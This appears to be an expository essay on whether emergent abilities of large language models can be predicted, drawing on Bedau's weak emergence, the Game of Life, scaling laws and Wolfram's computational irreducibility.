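# Which kinds of emergent AI behaviour are predictable in principle

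## What emergence means and what counts as predicting it

A system shows emergence when it has properties or behaviour that its parts do not have on their own. For example, ant colonies form trails that no single ant plans, and markets produce prices that no single trader sets. Philosophers and physicists have used the word for well over a century. Since about 2022, many machine-learning researchers have used it for abilities that AI systems develop without anyone having programmed them.

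Most of the discussion concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their developers write a learning procedure and supply text, but don't write rules for grammar, arithmetic or computer code, and they find out much of what a new model can do by testing it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls such abilities "discovered, not designed". Some of them surprised the developers but may still have been predictable.

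### Parts and wholes

The concept of emergence assumes two levels of description. The micro level consists of the system's parts, their states, and the rule by which those states change. A complete account of these gives the micro facts. The macro level is the system as a whole. What counts as micro or macro depends on the purpose, since a biochemist treats a living cell as a whole and somebody studying the organism treats it as a part. A macro property is one that the whole can have but no single part can. Being good at French, for instance, is a macro property of a language model because no single number inside the model can have it.

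In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau writes that emergent phenomena seem to depend on the processes underneath them and yet be in some way independent of those processes. He distinguishes three kinds of emergence, which reconcile these two features differently.

Nominal emergence requires only a macro property, which is a property that the whole has and its parts lack. Water in a cup is fluid and transparent, for example, but a single water molecule is neither. Bedau grants that this notion is very broad, because it includes properties that are easy to work out. The individual points of a circle have no shape, but anyone who knows that they all lie at the same distance from a centre can immediately derive that they form a circle.

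Weak emergence is a narrower notion, in which the macro property follows from the micro facts but can be derived only by stepping through all the interactions of the parts. A traffic jam is a plausible everyday case. The jam consists only of cars, and each driver reacts to the car in front, but predicting exactly where it will form may require following the cars one by one.

Strong emergence is the much bolder idea that a whole has causal powers that do not follow from its parts at all, so that even someone who knew every fact about the parts could not explain what the whole does. Consciousness is the usual candidate. On this view, the pain of a toothache has effects of its own, beyond those of the nerve cells. Bedau does not think the idea incoherent, but he writes that "strong emergence starts where scientific explanation ends" and finds no evidence that it plays any role in current science.

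Strong emergence plays little part in claims about AI either, and CSET dismisses it in a footnote as inapplicable to this kind of machine learning. This is because a computer carries out every step of a model's training and answers as arithmetic on stored numbers. Bedau counts any chance events among the micro facts. One may still wonder whether a machine could have experiences, but nobody needs strong emergence to explain a model that has learned to add. If the model's behaviour is unpredictable, there must be another cause, such as missing information or the lack of a shorter calculation.

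Philosophers often test these ideas on cellular automata. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Cellular Automata* (Rollier, 2024) says that John von Neumann first defined them while trying to explain how living things reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* describes the simplest case, a row of cells that are each either on or off. At every tick, each cell takes a new state, which a fixed rule determines from the cell's current state and those of its neighbours. The starting pattern and the rule are therefore the only micro facts. One of Bedau's examples uses an endless square grid on which a dead cell comes alive if any of its eight neighbours is alive, and living cells never die. A single living cell grows into a block of 3 by 3, then 5 by 5, and after *t* ticks there are (2*t* + 1)² living cells. That formula is a shortcut derivation because it gives the state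 after a million ticks without working through the ticks in between. Bedau argues that some other rules, though hardly longer to write down, allow no such formula.

### Training a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The function takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The weights start out random, so the predictions are useless at first. In each training step, the computer runs the model on a batch of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable.

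The loss measures a model's error. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. The loss would be about 1.39 if that probability were one quarter, and zero if it were one.

Computing power, or compute, is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so repeating the same recipe with another seed yields a somewhat different model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that developers save partway through training and can test like a finished model. In the vocabulary of emergence, the initial weights, the data in order and the learning rule are the micro facts of a training run, and the ability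 to add is a macro property.

Although nobody sets the weights by hand, the loss of the finished model follows a regular pattern. Researchers train a series of models of different sizes and fit a curve to the results, which they call a scaling law. Its basic form is

loss = *a*·*C*^(−*b*) + *c*

where *C* is the computing power, or in other versions the size of the model or the amount of data. The term *a*·*C*^(−*b*) is the part of the loss that more computing power can remove. The letter *a* sets how large that part is to begin with, and *b* sets how fast it shrinks. In many experiments on language models *b* is small, as Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes, and this makes progress expensive. Take *b* = 0.05 as an illustration. Ten times the computing power then removes about 11 per cent of the reducible loss, and to halve it one needs about a million times as much.

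The constant *c* is a floor on the loss. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders (2024)* explains that text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model could not bring the loss to zero. For example, "she opened the" may be followed by "door" or "letter". Leaving *c* out of the fit can easily make the estimate of *b* too small by more than a factor of two, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws (2026)*.

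The word "law" is a little too strong for scaling laws. Zhao describes them as empirical regularities that researchers can use within a family of models that share a design, data mixture, training method and way of testing. A scaling law is thus an empirical macro law, which researchers found by measuring many whole models and can use without knowing what any weight does.

### Abilities that small models lack

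Loss is an average over all kinds of text, but people usually care about particular abilities, such as arithmetic, and these improve less regularly with scale than loss does. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the definition of emergence that most of the field now uses in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger ones do, and they add that it therefore could not have been predicted simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph of score against scale, scores stay near chance up to some model size and then rise well above it.

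Their standard example is a test of short arithmetic problems, mainly three-digit addition and subtraction. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters; for LaMDA, a family of models from Google, the rise came at 68 billion. Low scores can mislead about what larger models will do, as they did on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Given one example of the task, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later rose above chance without the design change they had proposed. The size at which an ability appears is not fixed either, and Wei and colleagues expect that better data, among other things, could lower it.

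An ability that is "absent in small models" is "not predictable by extrapolation" only in a narrow sense. Extending a flat line of failing scores predicts more failing scores, so the same score on smaller models could not have been used to predict the ability. Some other measurement might have predicted it, and much of the later dispute over sudden jumps in scores is about that possibility.

In the older usage, emergence need not be sudden. Wei and colleagues start from the broader idea that a change in quantity brings about a change in kind, which they trace to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, point out that the laws of fluids are a textbook case of emergence and require no jump, only a new and more economical description of very many molecules. They also ask what "cannot be predicted"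 means, and do not accept a human observer's surprise as the answer. CSET also uses the older sense when it says that every ability of a neural network is emergent, since people design only the network's simple structure and its training algorithm.

Both usages are current, along with several more. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) survey the range in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, from G. H. Lewes, who wrote about emergence in evolution in the 1870s, through Anderson to John Hopfield, who in 1982 treated memory as a collective product of many simple neurons. They find that the popular press uses "emergent" for in-context learning, a model's capacity to pick up a task from a few examples in its instructions. They prefer a stricter test, adapted from Krakauer and colleagues, on which an ability is most convincingly emergent when a compact mechanism inside the model explains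 it. By that standard, a sudden rise in performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still defines emergent abilities by their sudden appearance past a threshold, though it sets out the objection alongside the definition.

A skill that improved steadily for years is emergent in the older sense but not in the newer one, and we can't tell from either classification whether anyone could have forecast it.

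### Four questions about "unpredictable"

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence (2023)* offers a cleaner way to put the matter. It measures how unpredictable an outcome is by the error of the best available forecaster:

unpredictability = min over *f* in *F* of E[ *S*( *f*(information), outcome ) ]

Here *F* is the set of forecasting methods that a given budget allows, *S* is a penalty for bad forecasts, and E is the average over cases. A larger budget can lower the result but never raise it. If the information fixes the outcome and *F* contains every method a computer could carry out, the result is zero. If the outcome depends partly on chance, some error remains. For a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the best forecast is a 70 per cent chance of heads, which has an average squared error of 0.21, and more computation cannot reduce that. Unpredictability is therefore always relative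 to something, and anyone making a claim about the predictability of AI behaviour has at least four things to specify.

A forecast of emergent behaviour may concern whether a behaviour will ever appear, when it will appear (at what model size or point in training), which of several behaviours will appear, or how strong it will be. Being able to predict one of these does not mean being able to predict the others. Zhao adds that a claim of emergence has no definite meaning unless it specifies the series of models, the task and the measure of success. Wei and colleagues observe that nobody is likely to know the full range of tasks a model can perform, and researchers are unlikely to forecast an ability they have not thought of.

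Predictability depends just as much on what information the forecaster has, which might be the micro facts of the run, results from smaller models, or earlier checkpoints of the same model. Results from smaller models do not include the random choices of the large run. If the behaviour depends on those choices, these results can support at most a probability, even though the full micro facts would fix the outcome.

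A forecast can give a system's average success rate or, more exactly, whether it will succeed in a particular case. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that each succeed 62.5 per cent of the time over all conditions. One fails on winding roads, so a passenger who looks at the map can predict fairly well how the journey will go. Two others fail in no simple pattern related to the road or fog, so single journeys with them are much harder to predict.

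Whether a behaviour is weakly emergent, in Bedau's sense, does not depend on who is predicting it. He imagines a calculator that makes no errors and works many orders of magnitude faster than any human. Even this calculator would have to go through the steps to predict weakly emergent behaviour. His definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If someone discovered a shortcut for predicting some system's behaviour tomorrow, that behaviour would turn out never to have been weakly emergent.

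A behaviour is unpredictable in principle, relative to given information and a given level of precision, if no possible calculator could work it out from that information beforehand. It is unpredictable in practice if a method exists but people lack the theory, data or computing power to use it. Most reports of surprising AI abilities are evidence only of unpredictability in practice, because they show that the people involved did not foresee the ability with the methods they had.

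### Three routes to a prediction

The most ambitious way to predict emergent behaviour is to derive it from the parts. The forecaster starts from the micro facts, or a simplified model of them, and calculates what the whole will do, as with the growing block of cells. Such a derivation can cover cases that nobody has observed, and it also explains them. But it is only useful in advance if it takes less work than running the system itself. Engineers can simulate traffic with far less effort than staging it would take, but an exact simulation of a training run repeats the run's arithmetic and so takes as much computation.

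Extrapolating an empirical macro law requires less understanding. The forecaster measures a series of smaller models or earlier checkpoints, fits a curve and extends it, trusting that the regularity will hold. Observation requires even less, since one only trains the model and tests it. This gives no forecast ahead of training, although the result may come well before the public uses the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes where extrapolation from smaller models predicted GPT-4's performance and where it failed. OpenAI fitted the scaling law above to much smaller models and, shortly after GPT-4's training run started, predicted its final loss with high accuracy. It also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, because a success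 rate close to zero is hard or impossible to estimate from small models. The forecasts were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. On a reasoning task named Hindsight Neglect, larger models had scored worse than smaller ones before GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI listed this case among the capabilities that remain hard to predict.

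## Behaviour that can be derived only by running the system

On Hindsight Neglect, scores fell as model size increased among the smaller models, so extending their trend could not have predicted GPT-4's result. A different calculation, such as one starting from the initial weights and the training data, might have predicted it. In his account of weak emergence, Bedau tries to state exactly what it would mean for a result to be derivable only by training the model.

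### Bedau's definition

Bedau begins with systems he calls locally reducible. Everything large in such a system is made of small parts, and all the properties of the whole result from those parts and their arrangement. A fixed rule determines how each part changes, given its own state and the states of its neighbours, so studying a part in isolation may not reveal what it will do among others.

Derivation by simulation means working out the state of every part of a system one step at a time, and from those states determining the condition of the whole at any later time. It requires all the micro facts, including a record of any parts that enter or leave the system. Given those facts, it is always possible in a locally reducible system, though it may take a very long time.

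Some systems also allow a shortcut derivation, such as the formula (2*t* + 1)² for the growing block of cells. In *Weak Emergence*, the paper that introduced his definition, Bedau (1997) adopts from earlier work on chaos the point that the effort of a simulation is roughly proportional to how far ahead it goes. The formula, however, takes hardly more work for a distant tick than for a near one.

A macro property is weakly emergent if and only if it can be derived from all the system's micro facts, but only by simulation. Requiring that it be derivable excludes strong emergence, and requiring simulation excludes properties that follow too easily from the parts, like the circle's shape. If a derivation without simulation exists, the property is not weakly emergent, even if nobody has found that derivation.

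Bedau grants that the boundary is not sharp. In a weaker version of the idea, a shortcut exists in principle but people have to simulate in practice. In a stronger version, simulation is the only method, and it is infinitely long or too large for anyone to carry out. In his central case, which lies between these, the simulation is finite and feasible. A completed training run is feasible, so if a model's abilities are weakly emergent at all, they belong to the central case.

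### The Game of Life

Most of Bedau's examples come from the Game of Life, a cellular automaton that the mathematician John Conway devised in the 1960s. On an endless square grid, a living cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.

Many starting patterns are easy to follow. A single living cell dies at once. A 2-by-2 block is a still life, meaning that it never changes, because each of its cells has three living neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two. A row of three cells, called a blinker, switches between horizontal and vertical at every tick, so after a million ticks, an even number, it will lie as it started. A five-cell pattern called a glider reappears every four ticks, one cell further along the diagonal. A glider gun, one of the larger patterns Bedau illustrates,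 sends out a new glider every 46 ticks, so it will have sent out about 21,700 after a million ticks if nothing gets in the way. The Game of Life therefore allows shortcuts for some starting patterns, and whether a property is weakly emergent depends on the starting pattern as well as the rule.

The R pentomino also has only five cells, in a shape a little like the letter R, but it spreads irregularly, scattering debris and throwing off gliders. Bedau asks whether the number of living cells will grow for ever, as it would if the pattern never stopped producing gliders. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out is to run it. The number stops growing after 1,103 ticks, when the pattern has settled into still lifes and blinkers that fit into an area of 51 by 109 cells, leaving aside the gliders that have flown away.

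Running the pattern for a finite number of ticks cannot by itself show that growth has ended for good. One must also show that the still lifes never change, that the blinkers only alternate between two states, and that the departing gliders will never hit anything. This argument is short and requires no further simulation, but nobody could begin it until the simulation had produced the final pattern.

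### Laws found by watching

Bedau compares the Game of Life with two variants. In 3-3 Life, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives on the same condition. In 2-2 Life, the required number is two in both cases. He started all three systems from the same random pattern, a 50-by-50 square with 30 per cent of its cells alive. In the Game of Life the pattern took over 700 ticks to settle. In 3-3 Life it had collapsed by tick 14 into six blinkers and one still life. In 2-2 Life a disorderly "slime" of living and dead cells spread outwards and had more than quadrupled in size by tick 100.

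Other starting patterns led to the same kinds of result in 3-3 Life and 2-2 Life. Two 30-cell patterns in 2-2 Life that differed only in the position of one cell produced slimes that differed in detail but looked alike overall. So after a little experience, anyone can predict collapse in 3-3 Life and spreading chaos in 2-2 Life. But one must still run the system tick by tick to learn which small patterns will survive the collapse, or which cells of the slime will be alive at tick 100.

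The forecasts of collapse and chaos rest on empirical macro laws, which people learned by watching many runs. A derived law follows from the micro-level rule by exact inference, so it needs no observations and holds in every case that meets its conditions. On Bedau's account, a property can be weakly emergent and still easy to predict. Everybody expects growth in 2-2 Life, but that expectation comes from earlier runs. Bedau counts the growth as weakly emergent because he sees no way to derive it from the micro facts without simulation.

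Empirical macro laws can also be statistical. Bedau considers whether a random pattern in the Game of Life will produce, within 100 ticks, a glider that survives for at least twelve more. For most such patterns, he sees no way to tell in advance. But running many of them shows how often this happens, which yields a small law giving the probability for random patterns in general. *Determinism, predictability and open-ended evolution* describes a related practice in the study of complex systems, in which researchers compare simulations run with many different settings to make qualitative predictions.

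In a model of evolution by the physicist Norman Packard, researchers could predict which way the average mutation rate would move, but not what any particular agent would do. The model's simple agents search a grid for resources, and their genes determine how they respond to what they sense. Experiments with fixed mutation rates had shown that populations did best when the rate was just below a transition zone, which lay roughly between 0.001 and 0.01. Below that zone the genes hardly changed, and above it they were in constant disorder. Bedau and his colleagues therefore expected that if each agent carried a gene for its own mutation rate, evolution would drive the rates into this zone, and it did. They also expected that a population that suddenly lost everything it had learned would need more mutation for a while. At step 333,333 of one run they scrambled the genes that governed behaviour,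 and the average mutation rate rose sharply, then fell again as the population recovered.

Regularities of this kind hold because the details can vary without changing the outcome. Bedau compares two streams of six evenly spaced gliders in the Game of Life. One comes from a glider gun, and any other gun of that type would have produced the same stream. The other comes from a heap of debris that happens to emit six gliders in a row. The behaviour of the cells explains both streams, but the gun's stream also has a general explanation that would still hold if the cells were different. The accidental stream supports no macro law, so seeing it would not let anyone forecast what a slightly different heap would do.

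An empirical law may fail for cases unlike those observed. Eppstein (2009), in *Growth and Decay in Life-Like Cellular Automata*, points out that random patterns reveal little about the Game of Life. They leave behind mostly small still lifes and oscillators that repeat every two ticks. In another researcher's experiments, one oscillator with a period of eight turned up about once in 33 million patterns. Enthusiasts, however, have built a gun with over 26,000 living cells that emits fast-moving patterns, which nobody would have found by chance. Bedau's law that every starting pattern in 3-3 Life collapses could fail for the same reason. Eppstein proves for 64 related rules that no pattern can spread without limit, but the proof doesn't cover 3-3 Life because it requires that no cell survives with five or fewer living neighbours.

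Eppstein's paper contains a derivation for 2-2 Life of the kind Bedau thought unavailable. In a 2-by-2 block, the two living cells on the upper edge are both neighbours of each of the two dead cells directly above them, so those two come alive. The other dead cells in that row have at most one living neighbour and stay dead. The new upper edge therefore has exactly two living cells, in the middle, and the same thing happens at every later tick and on the other three sides. After *k* ticks, the smallest square containing the pattern is 2*k* + 2 cells wide. The upper-edge argument does not depend on the cells further in, so it applies to any starting pattern whose outermost row on one side contains two adjacent living cells and no others.

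This is a shortcut for deriving how the pattern spreads, but not how many cells are alive or how they are arranged inside the square. By Bedau's standard, spread from these starting patterns was never weakly emergent, even when people knew about it only from experience.

### How anyone could know that no shortcut exists

In 1997 Bedau admitted that he knew of no proof that the R pentomino requires simulation, and that there might not be one. He still thought such claims could have strong empirical support. This is reasonable for the R pentomino, since people have studied the Game of Life for more than half a century, but the case of 2-2 Life shows that a short argument can escape notice.

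Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, looks for stronger evidence in the theory of computation. He uses a 1992 result by Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis about a set of identical machines, each in one of several states. At every step, all the machines receive the same signal, 0 or 1, which determines how they change. A global rule sets the signal based on how many machines are in each state. The problem is to predict the state of the whole set at time *T*. A few digits can express even a very distant *T*, so a method that steps through all the times before *T* counts as slow.

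How hard prediction is depends on the global rule. Some rules do not single out any state, such as one that sets the signal to 0 when all states are equally common and to 1 otherwise. For these rules there is a fast method, whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the length of the problem. Other rules do single out a state, such as one that sets the signal to 0 when more than half the machines are in state A. Prediction is then PSPACE-complete, which means that it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Buss and colleagues write that "there seems to be no better prediction method other than simulation".

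Huneman concludes that the difference between the two groups lies in the systems themselves, since one problem would remain harder than the other even for a mind with unlimited powers. This result depends on the assumption that PSPACE-complete problems have no fast solution, which nearly all specialists believe but nobody has proved. It also concerns a whole class of problems, so some members of the class may be easy.

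Bedau draws an argument from Conway's work that has the second limit too. Conway proved that one can build a general-purpose computer out of gliders and guns, so no single method can decide for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. This is a theorem, but it does not rule out a shortcut for the R pentomino or any other particular pattern.

Huneman also changes the use of "emergent" so that it applies to processes, and to the patterns they produce only in a derived sense. This is because the same pattern can arise in different ways. Take a row of cells that are alternately on and off, with a rule that makes each of them switch at every tick. Its state at tick *n* depends only on whether *n* is odd or even. But the same blinking pattern can appear as the end state of a long and complicated process in a model of how local customs arise among people who imitate their neighbours.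 On this view, an AI ability such as addition is never weakly emergent in itself. It might be weakly emergent in a model that acquired it through a long training run, but it would not be in a network whose weights an engineer had calculated by hand to make it add.

### Knowledge or the world

The philosopher Jessica Wilson objects that Bedau's definition describes only the limits of our knowledge. According to Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Wilson reasons that because Bedau agrees that a weakly emergent whole is nothing over and above its parts, the lack of a shortcut seems to affect only how people can find out about the whole.

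Berenstain replies that when a limit holds for all possible observers, it probably has its source in the world. The first example comes from an earlier defence of Bedau. An irrational number is one that nobody can write as a ratio of two whole numbers. This definition is worded in terms of what people cannot do, but the same numbers meet it whoever is trying. Berenstain adds that Georg Cantor proved that one cannot pair off the whole numbers with the real numbers, and nobody thinks a cleverer mathematician might succeed.

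Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, gives a similar answer. He locates weak emergence in the network of causes among a system's parts, which is so tangled that an explanation has to "crawl the causal web". That network exists whether or not anyone wants to explain it. But in the earlier discussion of the two glider streams, he concedes part of the objection by saying that the accidental stream is independent of its parts only in the sense that people cannot follow the details. He attributes a stronger independence only to cases like the glider gun.

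Wilson could accept that whether a shortcut exists is an objective matter and still deny that this gives the whole any existence of its own. A forecaster can leave that dispute open, because it doesn't affect what anyone can calculate. It matters more to the forecaster that Berenstain's examples rest on proofs, Cantor's and those showing that particular numbers are irrational, while no such proof is known for the R pentomino. The comparison therefore supports the definition but doesn't show that the R pentomino meets it.

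Berenstain also thinks the definition is too broad. A completely random scatter of cells may be impossible to derive without simulation, but it has no pattern to call emergent. Berenstain therefore adds that the outcome must be compressible, meaning that it can be described more briefly than by listing every cell. This condition includes an endless chequerboard and excludes a random scatter. It would also include a model's ability to add, since "it gives the correct sum" is much shorter than a table of all its answers.

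### A training run as its own simulation

Applying the definition to a language model means listing the micro facts of its training run. An exact list includes the initial weights, the data in order, the learning rule and how the hardware rounded each result. Rounding matters because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and processors working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which can change the last digit of the sum. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) discusses this problem and cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen, who found that changing a single initial weight by about one ten-billionth could have as much effect as replacing all the initial weights with new random ones. Bedau allows for such rounding differences, which are accidents in his terms.

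A training run also has to count as locally reducible. It does if one divides each training step into single operations, even though the change in one weight over a whole step depends on the model's error and so on almost all the other weights. Each multiplication or addition uses only a few stored numbers, and a fixed rule determines which. At that level, training is a very long series of small local changes, much like the updates of a cellular automaton.

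One can therefore derive everything about the finished model from the micro facts, but only by repeating the training run. Bedau remarks that natural systems "simulate" themselves in a trivial sense, and a training run does so almost literally, because it is already a computation.

A shortcut would have to reach the result with much less work than running the system. Suppose a model has a single weight, and each training step removes a tenth of the distance between the weight and its best value. If that distance is *d* at the start, it is *d* × 0.9^*t* after *t* steps. Say the model begins to give acceptable answers when the distance has fallen to 1 per cent of *d*. The formula gives step 44, without anyone working through the 43 steps before it. Researchers have also solved the training of some less trivial networks. For a large language model, a shortcut would be a calculation from the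 micro facts that showed, for instance, when the model would learn to add, without going through the whole run.

Bedau's definition applies to one property at a time, so a shortcut would not have to predict the final value of every weight. A property that covers many possible outcomes may have a shortcut even when the exact outcome has none, as with the spread of the slime in 2-2 Life. A fitted scaling law would not count as a shortcut in his sense, however accurate it was, because it is based on observations of other models. Like the law of spreading chaos, it lets people forecast something they may be unable to derive.

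The same distinction applies to a model that has already been trained. One can find out how well it adds three-digit numbers by running it on all 810,000 ordered pairs, which is again derivation by simulation. The shortcut would be to show from the weights that the model must add every pair correctly.

### Havlík's argument

Havlík, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the abilities of language models are emergent in much the way Bedau describes. Each artificial neuron performs a simple, well-understood operation, but he maintains that one cannot analytically infer what the whole model will do from the behaviour of its neurons, or predict unambiguously what it will learn from its data. He concludes that predicting a model's abilities beforehand is "very difficult and probably impossible". He compares networks with cellular automata and suggests that the only way to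 learn which abilities will arise is to train the model.

He offers the comparison only as a hypothesis that a similar principle might apply. Later in the paper he writes more definitely that there is no satisfactory way, even in principle, to deduce a model's ability to generalise from a detailed description of its neurons. If this means that every derivation has to go through the steps, such abilities would be weakly emergent. He bases the claim on the complexity of the networks, their sensitivity to small changes, and the difficulty other sciences have had in deriving the behaviour of wholes from that of their parts.

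Complexity alone does not show that a system's behaviour can be derived only by running it. The growing block has an exact formula even though its rule is nonlinear, meaning that the effects of the system's parts do not simply add up. For example, a dead cell with eight living neighbours is no more alive at the next tick than one with a single living neighbour. The nonlinearity of neural networks, which Havlík stresses, therefore does not show that they lack a shortcut. Bedau notes that context-dependent interactions are necessary for weak emergence but not sufficient. A network with billions of weights is far more complicated than a growing block, which makes a shortcut less likely but does not rule one out.

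Training's sensitivity to tiny changes is good evidence that nobody could predict the exact final weights from an approximate description of the start, but much weaker evidence that nobody could predict the model's abilities. In 2-2 Life, moving one cell changes the details of the slime, but chaos spreads either way. If a small change to one weight has the same effect as a new seed, then whether an ability is predictable depends partly on how much it varies between seeds. An ability that nearly every seed produces may be predictable even though no two runs end with the same weights.

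Havlík also argues from physics. Physicists discovered the ideal gas law before they could explain it by the motion of molecules, and some researchers hope for a similar explanation of scaling laws. Havlík answers that philosophers still dispute whether the laws of heat can be derived from the behaviour of molecules, because the supposed derivations rely on approximations and on quantities known from experiment. He infers that in many fields the behaviour of the whole does not follow clearly from that of the parts. But an unsettled dispute in physics cannot establish that no derivation exists for neural networks. Engineers also make excellent predictions with the gas laws, so even if he is right about physics, the lack of a strict derivation would not make a model's abilities unpredictable.

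His further claim that one cannot work back from a model's abilities to its neurons is probably true, because many different sets of weights can produce the same ability, just as many pairs of numbers add up to ten. But it has no bearing on forecasts, which work from the weights to the abilities, just as anyone who knows the two numbers can add them.

Havlík's evidence does support the claim that no general shortcut is known. He quotes researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who say that they understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly but not why it leads to the behaviour they see. But this describes what was known in 2023, and Bedau's definition depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. To show that no shortcut exists, Havlík would need a result like that of Buss and colleagues for a class of networks that includes real language models, and a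 reason to think that real training runs are among the hard cases, but he offers neither.

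## Whether computational irreducibility rules out forecasting

In his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that almost every process that looks complicated, whether in a computer or in nature, is computationally irreducible. This means that nobody can compute its outcome with substantially less work than running it takes. If this broad claim is right, the training of a large language model is very probably irreducible too, and a separate proof for language models is unnecessary.

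### Wolfram's four classes

Wolfram studied rows of cells that are each either on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be on or off in eight ways, and a rule gives a result for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram names each rule after the binary number formed by writing its eight results in a fixed order as ones and zeros. Under Rule 254 (11111110 in binary), a cell is on at the next step if at least one of the three cells is on now. Under Rule 110 (01101110), it is off at the next step if all three are on now, if none is, or if only the left one is.

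Wolfram sorted cellular automaton rules into four classes by the patterns they produce. In class 1, which includes Rule 254, the row of cells settles into a uniform state. Class 2 rules produce simple repeating patterns. Class 3 patterns look random, and class 4 patterns, such as those of Rule 110, mix order with disorder. Simple formulas predict the outcome in classes 1 and 2, but Wolfram claimed that in classes 3 and 4 the only way to find the outcome is to run the rule.

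He based this on a conjecture that every process that doesn't settle down or repeat itself is a universal computer, meaning it can carry out any computation if it starts from the right pattern. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, but such proofs exist for only a few other automata.

How a pattern looks is poor evidence that it has no shortcut. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) gives Rule 90 as an example of class 3, yet it has a shortcut. Under this rule, a cell is on if exactly one of its two neighbours was on one tick earlier. The same relation holds over any number of ticks that is a power of two. After 1,024 ticks, for example, a cell is on if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was on at the start. Since a million is the sum of seven powers of two, seven such jumps give the row after a million ticks.

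### Why philosophers wanted irreducibility

Tabatabaei Ghomi explains the appeal of Wolfram's idea by comparing a pendulum with a pinball machine. The position of an ideal pendulum at time *t* is

*x*(*t*) = *A* cos(*ωt*)

where *A* is the size of the swing and *ω* sets how fast it repeats. Nobody has a formula like this for the ball in a pinball machine. But nobody had one for the pendulum either before the invention of trigonometry, so perhaps some future mathematician will find one for pinball. If the ball's path is computationally irreducible, no mathematician ever will.

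Computational irreducibility appealed to Bedau and Huneman, who wanted emergence to be more than temporary ignorance. According to *Emergence* (2025), David Chalmers associates weak emergence with unpredictability in practice and strong emergence with unpredictability in principle. Irreducibility seemed to offer a middle position, because it would limit what any observer could predict without requiring strong emergence.

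However, Wolfram did not define exactly what counts as less work or prove that the systems he had in mind are irreducible. Tabatabaei Ghomi therefore considers several possible meanings of the claim and what kind of prediction each would rule out.

### The halting problem

The interpretation closest to Wolfram's own writing relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for all programs. If a program that could, a checker, existed, one could write a second program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running for ever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs for ever". Either prediction would be wrong, so the checker cannot exist. Because Rule 110 can carry out any computation, no single method can predict, for every starting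 pattern, whether a computation in Rule 110 will finish.

No future discovery can get around this theorem, but like Conway's result for the Game of Life, it applies only to a method that must work in all cases. Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that many methods may still each work for a large group of cases. For instance, a program without loops always stops, and so does one that only counts down from ten. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" can be right whenever it gives a definite answer.

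Only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable in Turing's sense, so a single yes-or-no question about one program with one input is never undecidable. Of two trivial programs, one that prints "yes" and one that prints "no", one gives the correct answer, even if nobody can tell which.

### Faster and slower algorithms

Irreducibility might instead mean that no faster algorithm exists. To examine this, Tabatabaei Ghomi asks how many bacteria there will be after *n* generations, starting from one, if each divides in two every generation and none die.

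Algorithm A adds one new bacterium for each one present, so it performs 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(*n*−1) = 2^*n* − 1 additions. Algorithm B doubles the total once per generation, which takes *n* steps. Algorithm C calculates 2^*n* by repeated squaring, so its number of steps grows only as the logarithm of *n*. For 16 generations, A needs 65,535 steps, B needs 16 and C needs four (2² = 4, 4² = 16, 16² = 256 and 256² = 65,536).

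*Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) calls a function irreducible if every program that computes its *n*th value must pass through all the earlier values, or through results from which one can very quickly recover them. If A and B were the only ways to count the bacteria, B would be irreducible, because A is slower and goes through the same totals. This definition is stricter than the one some people use, which requires only that there be no formula like the one in C. Even if C were impossible, anyone could use B to predict the result of A with far less work.

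Definitions of this kind compare how running times grow as *n* increases, so they place little constraint on short runs. Tabatabaei Ghomi adds an algorithm B′, which is as good as B by this measure but takes more steps. Suppose B′ performs 1,000 useless steps and then doubles in the same way as B. For nine generations, B′ takes 1,009 steps, while A takes 511. A therefore finishes first, so it can be used to predict the output of B′. From ten generations on, B′ is faster, and for very large *n* its useless steps hardly matter. So a process that is irreducible in this sense may still be predictable over any limited time.

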